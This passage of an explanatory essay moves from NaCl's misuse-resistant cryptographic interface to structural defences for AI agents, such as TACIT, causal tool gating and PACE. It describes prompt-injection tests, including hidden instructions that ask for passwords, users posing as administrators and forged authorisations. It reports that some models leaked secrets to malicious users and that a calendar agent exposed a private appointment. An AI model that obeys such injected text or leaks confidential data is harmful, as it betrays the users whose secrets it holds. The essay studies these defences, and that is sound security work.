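NaCl could have picked a random nonce inside the function. Its nonces are 24 bytes long, so even after 2³² messages the chance of a repeat would be about 2⁻¹²⁹. With the 12-byte nonces common elsewhere, the chance would be about 2⁻³³. But random nonces don't stop replays, in which an attacker records a valid packet and sends it again. The usual defence is to number the packets and reject any packet whose number isn't higher than the last one. The packet number can then also serve as the nonce. However, an eavesdropper who can see the packet numbers can tell how much traffic someone has sent.

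Bernstein and colleagues concluded that applications need different ways of handling nonces, and that a version of crypto_box without a nonce would have complicated all the software then using NaCl. They thought cryptographers, rather than ordinary programmers, should also take care of nonces, in the higher-level protocols that call crypto_box. A programmer who calls crypto_box directly gets no such help, and a program that numbers its nonces from 1 again after a restart will reuse them.

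Better programming languages don't easily solve this. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) point out in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* that the Rust compiler can check that a nonce has the right length but not that it is new.

### Experiments and records from human programmers

NaCl's designers argued from past disasters and didn't test their interface on programmers. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) ran the first controlled experiment in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They emailed more than 52,000 Python developers at addresses found on GitHub, and 256 completed the study with usable answers. The researchers assigned each developer one of five libraries, three of which were promoted as easy to use (cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, a Python version of NaCl's descendant libsodium) and two of which were not (PyCrypto and M2Crypto).

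Some participants worked with a single shared key, which they had to generate, store in a password-protected file and use for encryption. Others did similar tasks with public and secret keys, and also had to check a certificate, a signed statement of whose public key is whose. The researchers graded whether each program worked and, if it did, whether it was secure. For the shared-key tasks, their statistical model gives the following odds relative to PyCrypto, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

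| Library | Odds that a program works | Odds that a working program is secure |
|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| cryptography.io | 1.7 | 19 |
| PyNaCl | 1.6 | 11 |
| Keyczar | 0.10 | 25 |

The estimates are rough (PyNaCl's 11 could plausibly be from 4 to 29), but the security advantage of the three simpler libraries is far too large to be chance. Keyczar's figure is the hardest to interpret. Its documentation was so poor that participants produced only 23 working programs with it, and those who succeeded may have been better programmers.

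The errors fit the theory behind NaCl. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, a cipher so weak that by 2014 anyone could pay an online service under $100 to crack a key within a day. Nine of them had followed blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code. PyNaCl users couldn't make this mistake because PyNaCl didn't let them choose a cipher.

But participants still made mistakes on tasks just beyond what the library covered. PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into an encryption key, so participants who needed to store a key securely had to invent their own method. They often used a plain hash, which lets an attacker test password guesses very quickly. A similar problem arose with cryptography.io, which has a simple layer named "recipes" and a low-level one named "hazmat", for hazardous materials. It is reasonable to offer experts a low-level layer, but participants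 needed this one for ordinary tasks. The shared-key tasks mostly needed only recipes, while the public-key tasks mostly needed hazmat, and there the library's advantage over PyCrypto fell from a factor of 19 to about 1.5.

No participant wrote a secure certificate check with any library. In 78 of 396 tasks, or about 20%, participants believed their program was secure when it wasn't.

Records of real vulnerabilities give an idea of how much a NaCl-style interface could prevent. Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, sorted 269 cryptographic flaws that a public database had listed between January 2011 and May 2014. Only 17% were in cryptographic libraries, and the other 83% were in the applications that used them, or should have. The 223 application flaws break down as follows:

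| Flaw in the application | Number |
|---|---|
| Sending, storing or logging data without encryption | 79 |
| Missing or inadequate certificate checks | 42 |
| Weak or outdated cipher | 35 |
| Secret key written into the program | 25 |
| Other errors in authentication | 22 |
| Predictable random numbers or weak keys | 20 |

An interface like NaCl's prevents the use of weak ciphers and most bad random numbers, and it might prevent many of the authentication errors. Together these make up at most 77 of the 223 cases, or about a third. The interface can't help programmers who never call it, and they account for the largest group of cases. It also can't check whether pk belongs to Bob, or whether sk is a constant that anyone can read in the program's source code.

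Counting flaws understates the importance of libraries, since a flaw in a library can affect every application that uses it. Lazar and colleagues describe a duplicated line in Apple's encryption code that turned off certificate checks on millions, perhaps billions, of devices for over a year. However, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) studied eight cryptographic libraries in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* and classed only about 27% of their vulnerabilities as cryptographic.

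### Cryptographic code written by AI

AI models now write much of the code that calls these libraries, and they make many of the same mistakes. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) had two models write programs with Java's standard security APIs, which leave many decisions to the caller. Among the programs that compiled and used the required API, 36.6% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misused it in at least one known way, as did 58.5% of those from the older Llama 3.3.

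The misuse was concentrated in tasks that need several security decisions, such as deriving a key from a password or opening a secure connection. GPT-5.5 made no detectable mistakes in digital signatures or public-key encryption. The researchers suggest that requests usually state what the program should do without specifying the security decisions, so the model makes some of them badly. Much the same diagnosis led to NaCl. The experiment probably overstates the problem for current coding agents, because the researchers turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning and gave it one attempt, with no chance to test or revise its code.

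A general instruction to write secure code lowered GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points. When the researchers supplied relevant entries from a list of 13 known mistakes, they found no misuse in 1,016 valid programs. But the list came from the same categories they used for grading, so the result doesn't show whether this works for mistakes that weren't on it.

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found flaws in 56% to 89% of Python programs, depending on which of seven AI models wrote them. Explicitly asking for security lowered the average only from 74.2% to 71.7%. The most common problems were authentication failures, and crypto_box handles authentication automatically. The totals are somewhat uncertain because another AI model did the grading, and human reviewers confirmed about 86% of its judgements in a sample. The grading scheme also treats a fixed signature algorithm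 as a possible flaw because it makes a later change harder, although NaCl's designers fixed the algorithm on purpose.

Elsayed and colleagues tested a narrower interface, in which a Rust program supplies little more than a key, a nonce and a message. Of 240 programs from three older models, only 56 compiled. One of those used the same nonce for two messages, and one had its secret key written into the code. The study's figure of 57% vulnerable programs comes almost entirely from programs that crash when they receive a malformed message, which is a milder problem. Two serious errors in 56 programs is a low rate compared with the Java and Python results, but the studies differ in so many ways that the interface may not be the reason. Nonce reuse is still the error one would expect with this kind of interface.

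Nobody seems to have repeated Acar and colleagues' experiment with AI models by giving the same model the same tasks with a broad library and with a NaCl-style one. Researchers have mostly tried changing the model or its instructions instead. For example, *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) describes adjusting a model's internal activations while it writes code, which raised the share of secure results by 5 to 15 percentage points. This makes the model less likely to use insecure calls but leaves them available.

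### The dispute over all-zero secrets

The longest-running unresolved question about Curve25519 concerns a check that its designer deliberately left out. If a dishonest Alice sends Bob a point of small order, his result is always ∞, so she learns nothing about his secret key. But Bob's program still has to return 32 bytes, and it returns 32 zeros, so anyone can guess the "shared secret".

Jean-Philippe Aumasson's 2017 post for Kudelski Security, *Should Curve25519 keys be validated?*, argues that programs should reject this result, because it is good practice to refuse invalid inputs even if nobody knows of an attack, and the check takes at most ten lines. In his example, if Alice published all-zero keys on the messaging app Signal, an eavesdropper could read the first message that anybody sent her, and she could blame a faulty random-number generator.

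In *X25519 and zero outputs* (2017), Trevor Perrin replied that Alice would only be attacking herself, since she could just as well publish the messages. She couldn't blame the generator for an invalid public key either, because the fixed bits in a Curve25519 secret key guarantee a valid one whatever the generator does. He argued more broadly that a protocol should never depend on the result of a key exchange with a dishonest person. X25519, the usual name for key exchange on Curve25519, became popular partly because its users had no check to forget or return code to ignore. The proposal would bring both back, and in libsodium the "ten lines" had come to about 80.

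Some real protocols, however, depended on the result. In an old version of the anonymity network Tor, a user's program encrypted its public value so that only the right server could read it, and then treated the value as a secret. The protocol used ordinary Diffie–Hellman, so a fake server could answer with 0, 1 or −1 and predict the shared key without reading the user's value. Tor's developers fixed this by rejecting such answers. Perrin considers the fix a patch on a bad design, which should never have used a public value as a secret.

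For ordinary key exchange, Perrin has the better argument, since neither side describes an attack on it that harms anyone except the dishonest person's own correspondents. For protocols that require more from the function, the check helps in some cases and gives false confidence in others, because it still accepts, for example, points on the twist and several encodings of the same key.

But a reader's comment under the Kudelski Security post describes an attack from the same year, by Daniel Genkin, Luke Valenta and Yuval Yarom, on libgcrypt's Curve25519 code, whose basic arithmetic wasn't constant-time. By sending unusual points and measuring the response, they could recover a secret key in as few as 11 attempts. The program checked its output, but only after the timing had leaked. The developers responded by checking the input, so validation protected users even though the flaw was in the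 arithmetic.

The official standard, published in 2016, left the check for zeros optional. Briar's *Check whether our key agreement procotols assume contributory behaviour* quotes a passage saying that software "MAY" perform it and telling protocol designers not to assume that both secret keys contribute to the result. Libraries then handled the check differently. According to Perrin, OpenSSL made it part of the function, libsodium added it without documenting it, and NaCl didn't have it. Mozilla's code includes a comment that validation isn't necessary in general, followed by a function that compares a key with twelve known bad values. A programmer who relies on the check can therefore lose it by switching libraries. Smith (2017), in the same *X25519 and zero outputs* discussion, sensibly suggested designing protocols that neither need the check nor break if a library performs it.

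### Protocols the curve wasn't designed for

Bernstein's protections cover the pitfalls he listed for key exchange. Monero used the curve in a currency, which introduced a flaw that let people spend a coin eight times. Key exchange works even if several points lead to the same result, but a currency needs each coin to have exactly one valid mark.

The fixed bits in secret keys can also cause problems when programmers use a library for something other than ordinary key exchange. Valsorda, a cryptographer who has maintained the Go language's cryptographic code, wanted to multiply a point by the product of two secret numbers, using an ordinary X25519 library. The product usually doesn't have the required bits, so the library overwrites them and multiplies the point by a different number. Valsorda and most of the people he asked had also misunderstood the purpose of the top bits. He later found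 a 2014 message in which Bernstein explained that they guard against a particular implementation error. The design ensures that programmers never need to know this for ordinary key exchange, but they do need to know it to adapt the design.

Ed25519 signatures have a related problem. A signature consists of a point R and a number s. If B is the standard base point, A the signer's public key and h a hash of R, A and the message, a program accepts the signature when

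sB = R + hA

Some programs multiply both sides of the verification equation by 8 before comparing them. This makes no difference for honest signatures, but a dishonest signer can add a point of small order to R. Multiplying by 8 turns the extra point into ∞, so these programs accept the signature, while programs that skip the multiplication reject it.

This doesn't let anyone forge another person's signature, and it hardly matters for an email, but it matters a great deal in a cryptocurrency, where thousands of computers have to agree on which payments are valid. In 2020, a contributor to Go asked whether its library should reject more of these unusual points. FiloSottile answered in *x/crypto/curve25519,crypto/ed25519* that changing the rules would split any cryptocurrency that relied on them, and that such projects should move to a separate library made for that purpose.

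### Compilers and quantum computers

NaCl's design requires constant-time code throughout the library, and reviewers can confirm this by reading the source. But the compiler that translates the source into processor instructions is only required to preserve the code's results, not its timing. It may turn an arithmetic swap back into a branch if that appears faster.

In 2016 Thierry Kaufmann and colleagues demonstrated a leak of this sort in a well-known Curve25519 program written to be constant-time. When compiling for 32-bit machines, Microsoft's compiler had translated the program's large multiplications into calls to a routine that took a shortcut when the upper halves of both numbers were zero. The programmer had followed the rules, and neither the curve nor the interface could have prevented the leak. Detecting it requires examining or timing the compiled program.

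Quantum computers pose a more fundamental limit. Bernstein and colleagues wrote that they didn't expect anyone to break NaCl's primitives before somebody built a large quantum computer, and that they would add replacements before then. But the replacements can't use the same function call. ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024, has public keys of 1,184 bytes in its middle version, compared with 32 for crypto_box. It also doesn't use the sender's secret key. Alice uses Bob's public key to create a fresh secret and a message from which Bob can recover it. Bob therefore can't tell from the exchange who sent the message, and the library needs another way to authenticate her.

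Programs that call crypto_box will therefore have to change, as will their stored keys and message formats. These changes won't protect messages already sent, because an eavesdropper could have recorded them and can decrypt them once a large enough quantum computer exists.

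## The case for tools that cannot express a harmful action

NaCl has no separate signature step for a programmer to forget. Some researchers want to make AI agents safer in a similar way, by leaving harmful functions out of their tools so that no model can call them. Without such a limit, an agent's behaviour depends on its training, its instructions and the text it happens to read, which vary between agents.

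Odersky and colleagues say most work on agent safety tries to make the model trustworthy. They would rather make the medium safe, meaning the language an agent uses to act. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) argues that training and instructions only lower the probability that a model misuses a tool, and that an attacker can raise it again. If the agent doesn't have the tool, the probability is zero. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds that a filter that stops most bad calls may not be good enough for medical records, since a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once.

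Training remains useful. Iyer and Babu treat it as a second layer of protection, for the actions that an agent's tools still allow.

### Preventing mistakes

The simplest cases involve no attacker. Anthropic's coding agent stopped getting file paths wrong after its developers made the tool accept only absolute paths, and Anthropic reports spending more time improving this agent's tools than its overall instructions. Anthropic also warns against formats that are hard for a model to write. A diff, a common format for editing code, starts each change with the number of lines it affects. A model writes from beginning to end, so it has to give this number before it has written the lines. If the tool takes the whole new version of the file instead, the model doesn't have to give a line count.

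A later guide, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, recommends combining steps that usually go together, much as crypto_box does. To arrange a meeting with an ordinary calendar API, an agent might list the users, list their events and then create a new event. A single scheduling tool finds a free time and books it, so the agent can't forget to look for conflicts. The guide also recommends rejecting inputs that don't fit a strict format, and naming an argument "user_id" instead of "user" to make clear that the tool expects an identifier. When Anthropic replaced long random identifiers with meaningful names or small numbers, its models made up fewer identifiers. This advice comes from one company's own testing and is mainly meant to help agents finish more tasks.

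Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, however, suggests giving a model tools it already knows well, such as bash, which runs any typed command. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a record at the time, with only bash and a text editor. Bash is useful to an agent because it can do almost anything, but that means it rules out hardly any mistakes, so the software around the model has to set the boundaries.

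Even narrow tools can do harm in combination. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting, and agrees when the agent offers to move the meeting. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. Nobody attacked this agent, and it needs all three tools to do its job. The harm came from moving private text from one tool to another, so preventing it requires a limit on where data can go.

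### How TACIT checks an agent's code

Odersky and colleagues' system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types), has such a limit. The agent writes its programs in Scala, and a compiler checks them before they run.

Every value in a Scala program has a type, such as String for text. The compiler uses types to catch errors like dividing a name by three. An experimental feature called capture checking adds permissions to the types. Permission to use a file, for example, is an object in the program, which we can call f. The program can't forge this object and has to get it from TACIT's library. A function that turns one piece of text into another without using any permissions has the type

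String -> String

while a function that also writes to the file has the type

String ->{f} String

The compiler works out {f} from the code, so the agent doesn't need to write it. A function is pure if it uses no permissions. A pure function can compute a result, but it can't write a file, contact a website or print anything.

TACIT relies on this to protect secrets. Whoever sets up the agent marks certain folders as classified, and the text of any file in them reaches the agent's program inside a wrapper of type Classified[String]. The program can't take the text out. It can only hand the wrapper a function to run on the text inside, using an operation called map:

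map(op: T -> U): Classified[U]

Here T is the type of the data in the wrapper and U is the type of the result, which stays wrapped. The plain arrow means that map accepts only pure functions. Suppose the program has read a secret key into a variable named secret. Then

secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)

produces the key in capital letters, still in a wrapper. But in

secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })

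the function uses the permission f, so it has the wrong type and the compiler rejects the program.

Permissions also expire. To open a folder, the program names it and supplies a block of code. TACIT gives the block a permission for that folder that lasts until the block ends. If the block returned a function that would read a file later, that function's type would have to list the permission. TACIT's library doesn't allow the permission in the type of a block's result, so the compiler rejects this program too. Network access and outside commands work the same way, with a list of permitted hosts or commands.

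An agent that couldn't work with confidential documents would be of limited use, so TACIT lets the program send classified text to a second model, which runs locally and has no tools. This model returns its answer in a wrapper. If the program prints the answer, the user sees the text on their screen, but the agent sees only the word "Classified" and a row of asterisks. The agent can have a contract summarised, save the summary and answer a follow-up question about its length without reading either text.

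Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent's main model may misbehave in any way, including by cooperating fully with an attacker. They still have to trust the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the program and the local model. Scala has features that would defeat the scheme, such as a command that makes the compiler treat a value as a different type, so TACIT forbids them in the agent's code. The library's developers can still use these features and are responsible for checking that they do so safely.

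A sandbox, the more common protection, limits which files and websites a program can reach. It wouldn't stop an agent from leaking a contract, because the agent has good reason both to read the file and to contact the company that runs its main model. The sandbox permits both operations, and the leak happens when the agent sends that company what it read in the file.

### Tests with and without types

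To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues set up a small software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks and 10 hidden instructions meant to make the agent reveal secrets, such as a fake error message that asks for a password. Pairing every task with every instruction gave 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user was malicious and either asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator in an emergency. Two models went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the Classified wrapper and once in plain text.

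The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Trials | With types | Without types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with hidden instructions | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 openly malicious | 100% | 81.8% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with hidden instructions | 100% | 97.5% |
| | 11 openly malicious | 100% | 27.3% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

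The totals without types look fairly good because most trials used hidden instructions, and both models ignored nearly all of them. When the user was openly malicious, MiniMax M2.5 gave away secrets in 8 of 11 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2. Eleven trials are very few, but the models had the same tasks and tools, and a gap that large illustrates what supporters of structural limits mean when they say that good behaviour varies with training.

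The 100% figures are less surprising, since the compiler rejects any program that leaks in the way the test measures. They show that the software works as designed and that two models didn't stumble on a gap, but not how long it would withstand a skilled attacker looking for one. They also cover only what reaches the agent and the company that runs its model. TACIT deliberately shows classified text to the person at the screen, so keeping secrets from a dishonest user still requires controlling who sits there.

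The agents remained useful with types. Sonnet answered correctly in 99.2% of the 120 trials of ordinary tasks with types and 83.3% without them, while MiniMax did so in 90.0% with types and 88.3% without. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's improvement is partly an artefact, because without types it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about a hidden instruction.

They also compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two tests of general usefulness. In τ²-bench, an agent handles simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The figures are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over ten runs:

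| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Shop, tool calls | Shop, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

TACIT did slightly better every time. Odersky and colleagues think that typed results and the compiler's error messages give a model clearer information than ordinary tool calls do. Agents had to correct and resubmit fewer than 8% of their programs. If the pattern holds, TACIT resembles Curve25519, where the safe method is also the convenient one. On the other test, SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real programming problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems.

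The safety results above all come from a test that TACIT's designers wrote. They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test built by a different group that covers banking, office work, messaging and travel. Across two models, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. The user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and the attacker had hidden a recommendation for a rival hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted the rival's name in the answer as a success for the attacker. TACIT's designers blame the scoring, since their rules allow public reviews to reach the user. They are right that no secret leaked, but the user did receive the attacker's advertisement, which TACIT's types aren't meant to prevent.

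It is harder to judge how much TACIT reduces an agent's usefulness on AgentDojo. Its agents completed between 40% and 69% of the users' tasks, depending on the model and the subject. Odersky and colleagues call this comparable to CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks data while a program runs and that also stopped all but one attack. But the individual results differ widely. On office tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 81.4% and TACIT 52.9%. On travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 1.4% and TACIT 64.3%. The comparison includes no unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how much usefulness is lost with either system.

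### Least privilege

TACIT's temporary permissions follow the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a program or person should have only the access the current job requires. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream agents instead receive authorisation once per session, for every tool on every connected service.

People and ordinary software rarely follow the principle either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The excess permissions may do little harm while unused, but the paper also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

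One response, described in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), is to use instructions and training to teach agents to retry a weak tool before turning to a powerful one. The powerful tool is still available, so the result depends on the model. A structural response would remove or narrow the tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things that can be restricted: the tools an agent can see, the step at which it can call them, the arguments it can supply, the data it gets back and the authority it can pass to another agent.

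Iyer and Babu work on the first two. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, decides before every step which tools the agent can see. Each tool comes with a description of the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisations it needs. Let s be the set of facts established so far, R the facts that a tool requires and α its authorisations. A tool of medium or high risk can appear only if

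R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s

which means that s contains everything in R and everything in α. The tool must also be the next step on a path from the present facts to the user's goal.

Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent first sees a search tool, then a tool for reading the email, then one for drafting a reply. The tool for sending appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user asks only for a summary, no path to the goal includes sending, so that tool never appears. The agent then has no way to forward the thread to a stranger, even if an instruction hidden in Dana's email tells it to.

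When several paths lead to the goal, the method picks the one with the lowest value of

number of steps + λ × total risk

where low-, medium- and high-risk tools count as 0, 1 and 4, and the operator chooses λ. At the recommended setting of λ = 2, one high-risk tool counts as much as eight extra steps. At λ = 0.5 it counts as only two, and the method sometimes headed for a risky shortcut, found that the authorisation was missing and gave up. It failed half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. So a setting that appears more permissive made the agent less useful without making it less safe.

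Iyer and Babu tested the method on about 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. They first used a simulated agent that obeys every hidden instruction if it can see the necessary tool. With λ = 2 it completed every ordinary task under all of the following arrangements:

| Tools the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the words of the request | 2.66 | 100% |
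| Those whose required facts are present | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those needed next, regardless of risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those that Risk-Aware Causal Gating allows | 0.18 | 0% |

They then replaced the simulated agent with seven real models from three families and compared the last two arrangements. All seven had the same results, 25% without the gate and 0% with it, and completed every task that needed a risky tool. The 25% reflects the test's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks under attack contain a dangerous shortcut. The simpler filter shows an agent little besides the shortcut at that point, and the researchers required the models to choose a tool wherever the software allowed it, so the models had little opportunity to refuse. The experiment confirms that a model can't call a tool that isn't there, but it gives almost no evidence of how often an attacker would succeed against these models in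 ordinary use.

The gate fails if an attacker can forge an authorisation. Iyer and Babu tried 240 attacks that wrote the required fact into the agent's records, and the success rate rose from 0% back to 25%, the same as without the gate. Their rule allows only trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user, to establish an authorisation, and never text from emails or web pages. They leave the software to enforce this rule for future work.

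Even if authorisation cannot be forged, somebody has to decide which steps grant it. Summer Yue wanted an agent to delete emails only after getting approval, and a gate of this kind could have enforced that. But in Iyer and Babu's test, reading an email counts as approval to delete it. An agent sorting through Yue's inbox would have read the emails anyway, so a useful gate would have had to wait for Yue's own approval.

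### Agents that can't do arbitrary tasks

Nobody has a reliable way to make language models ignore instructions hidden in the data they read. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer dependable safety guarantees as long as they rely on such models. They ask instead which more limited agents can do useful work. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

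They describe six ways to build an agent that deliberately can't do arbitrary tasks:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something very limited, such as yes or no. Another part of the system combines the answers.
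- **Dual model.** One model has tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the text but has no tools, and the first can refer to its answers only by a label, without seeing what they contain.
- **Code, then execute.** The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data.
- **Context minimisation.** The system deletes the user's request once it has served its purpose. A customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount gets a database search for current offers, and the model that presents the results never sees the customer's argument.

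Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use an assistant that finds and sorts files to show that different design patterns give up different things. With full access to the command line, the assistant can do everything a user might want, but a hidden instruction in any file could make it run any program. With a fixed list of commands, it is immune to hidden instructions but loses most of the benefit of having a language model do the searching. If it commits in advance to finding and moving files, a hidden instruction can still make it use those two commands to move private files to a public drive. The best design has a separate model look at each file and answer yes or no or choose a category, so a malicious file can affect only how that file is handled.

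The same design would help the recruiter whose model scores job applications. A separate model scores each CV, so a hidden instruction in one can't lower other candidates' scores. But it can still raise its author's score, which is what the candidate in the example wanted.

This kind of safety would make a programming agent less useful. In the strictest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, the agent sees only a formal description of outside code, with function names limited to 30 characters, for instance, and loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. The ten case studies are worked designs, not experiments, so they don't measure how much less such agents would get done. Doshi and colleagues also favour agents built for one task, and give another reason, which is that nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

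### Labels, outside programs and permitted tools

A fair objection is that the designers of these systems wrote most of the tests. Iyer and Babu call the lack of an independent test the most important gap in their evidence. But a structural guarantee depends less on tests than a trained habit does, because it also rests on an argument about the design that others can check. That argument is partly complete for TACIT. The core of Scala's capture checking has computer-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues still lack a full proof that the restricted language they give to agents provides all the guarantees they claim for it.

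A more practical difficulty is that people have to label the secrets. TACIT protects only the folders that somebody has marked, so it treats a password that a programmer pasted into an unmarked file as ordinary text. Doshi and colleagues write that systems of this kind generally depend either on labels that people add by hand, which is laborious, or on guesses by software, which are unreliable. They would require toolmakers to declare whether each tool only reads or also writes, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", and the system then asks the user. This works only if the toolmakers are honest and careful, which a company can probably expect for its own tools but not for those from an open market.

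A cautious default can reduce the work. For the calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues treat all details of an event as private from anyone not attending it, and software outside the agent blocks any email that breaks this rule. They tested this in a mathematical model of the agent, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The program soon found leaks in the model without rules but none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. They had not yet built a working version. With a strict default, the user also has to answer more questions, and people who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

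The effort of building such systems may be less of an obstacle. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of code, and the airline and shop versions each took a few hundred more, about as many as the ordinary tool descriptions they replaced.

Outside programs are a bigger problem for TACIT. Once an agent's code starts another program, the compiler can't check what that program does, so the protection depends on which commands are permitted. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only a few and also using a sandbox. This problem matters most in programming, where agents constantly run other software. Programming was also the one area where TACIT did slightly worse than ordinary tools. TACIT also doesn't prevent leaks through timing. An agent could reveal a secret bit by making its program take longer when the bit is 1. Constant-time code prevents similar leaks in cryptography.

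Finally, an agent can misuse a tool that it is allowed to use. Iyer and Babu's gate doesn't check what the agent sends after revealing the email tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. If the agent fixes its plan in advance, a hidden instruction in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change the message.

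*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap by checking each call just before it runs. It works out from the user's request what the agent may do, including which resources it may touch, with what arguments and for how long. It sets these permissions without using any text that the model wrote or read, so a web page can't add to them. It then compares the call's actual effects with the permissions. If the user asked for an email to John, an email to a stranger fails the check even though the agent may use the email tool.

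Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight existing benchmarks with three families of models. PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in 14. Agents lost at most three percentage points of usefulness. In a small additional test, attackers who adapted to the defence failed in all 30 attempts to make an agent exceed its authority.

The version that produced these results is looser than the one with the full mathematical guarantee. It can let through calls that one of its two checks blocked, and it can repair a call without rechecking it. Both versions cover only the effects and data flows developers described in advance. PACE also looks for known secrets in outgoing text, including in several encodings, but it misses a secret that the agent has paraphrased, translated or split up.

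PACE also takes its permissions from the user's request. This makes sense when the danger comes from a web page or a badly written tool, but it offers no protection against a malicious user whose request the available tools can carry out.

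## The case for limiting what a model can be asked or can return

Taking tools away from an agent doesn't stop a fraudster from getting it to write a fake bank message. A structural limit on this misuse would have to restrict the model's interface or the abilities it learns in training. Developers have tried both. So far the tightest limits are on models that do a single job, while chatbots still accept any request that someone can put into words.

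### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the general approach, in which developers let people use an AI system under controlled conditions without giving them a copy of it. The aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading widely while leaving the safe ones available.

Earlier debate was mostly about which models, code and papers to publish. Shevlane argued that this choice is too crude for something like a model, which is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. Sharing more or less of the file can't allow some uses and block others, because anyone with enough of it to run the model can put it to any use. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no replies or found a substitute for the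 missing code online and got all of them, including the offensive ones.

An API is a middle option between releasing a model for download and withholding it. The model stays on the developer's computers, and people send it requests. The developer can restrict the inputs, cap the number of requests and block particular users. The developer can also withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous, which it cannot remove from copies people have already downloaded.

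Shevlane distinguishes controls on use from controls on modification and reproduction. The second kind protects the first, because users who can retrain a model can remove its restrictions, and users who can collect enough of its outputs can train a copy without them.

OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, though OpenAI also had commercial reasons for keeping the model behind an API. OpenAI generally allowed uses such as picking out keywords from a passage, forbade spam, and considered others, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It also preferred narrow applications to open-ended ones, so a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable.

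A developer could build that chatbot by placing each user's question after a few sample questions and answers, including one in which the chatbot declined a question about an election. The model might not follow the pattern, so this isn't a structural limit. A page with a fixed list of mathematics problems would be one, but few people would prefer it to the chatbot. Anyone trying to narrow a general language model faces the same trade-off between a strict limit and a useful product.

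One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power, since they decide who can use which abilities and often profit from the decision. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments already do for shops that sell alcohol. He also doubts that giving everyone a copy of a model would spread power evenly, just as letting anyone buy handcuffs doesn't give them the police's power to arrest people. These are reasonable replies to the idea that companies must control access, but companies set all the limits described in the rest of this section, and their commercial and safety reasons are often hard to separate.

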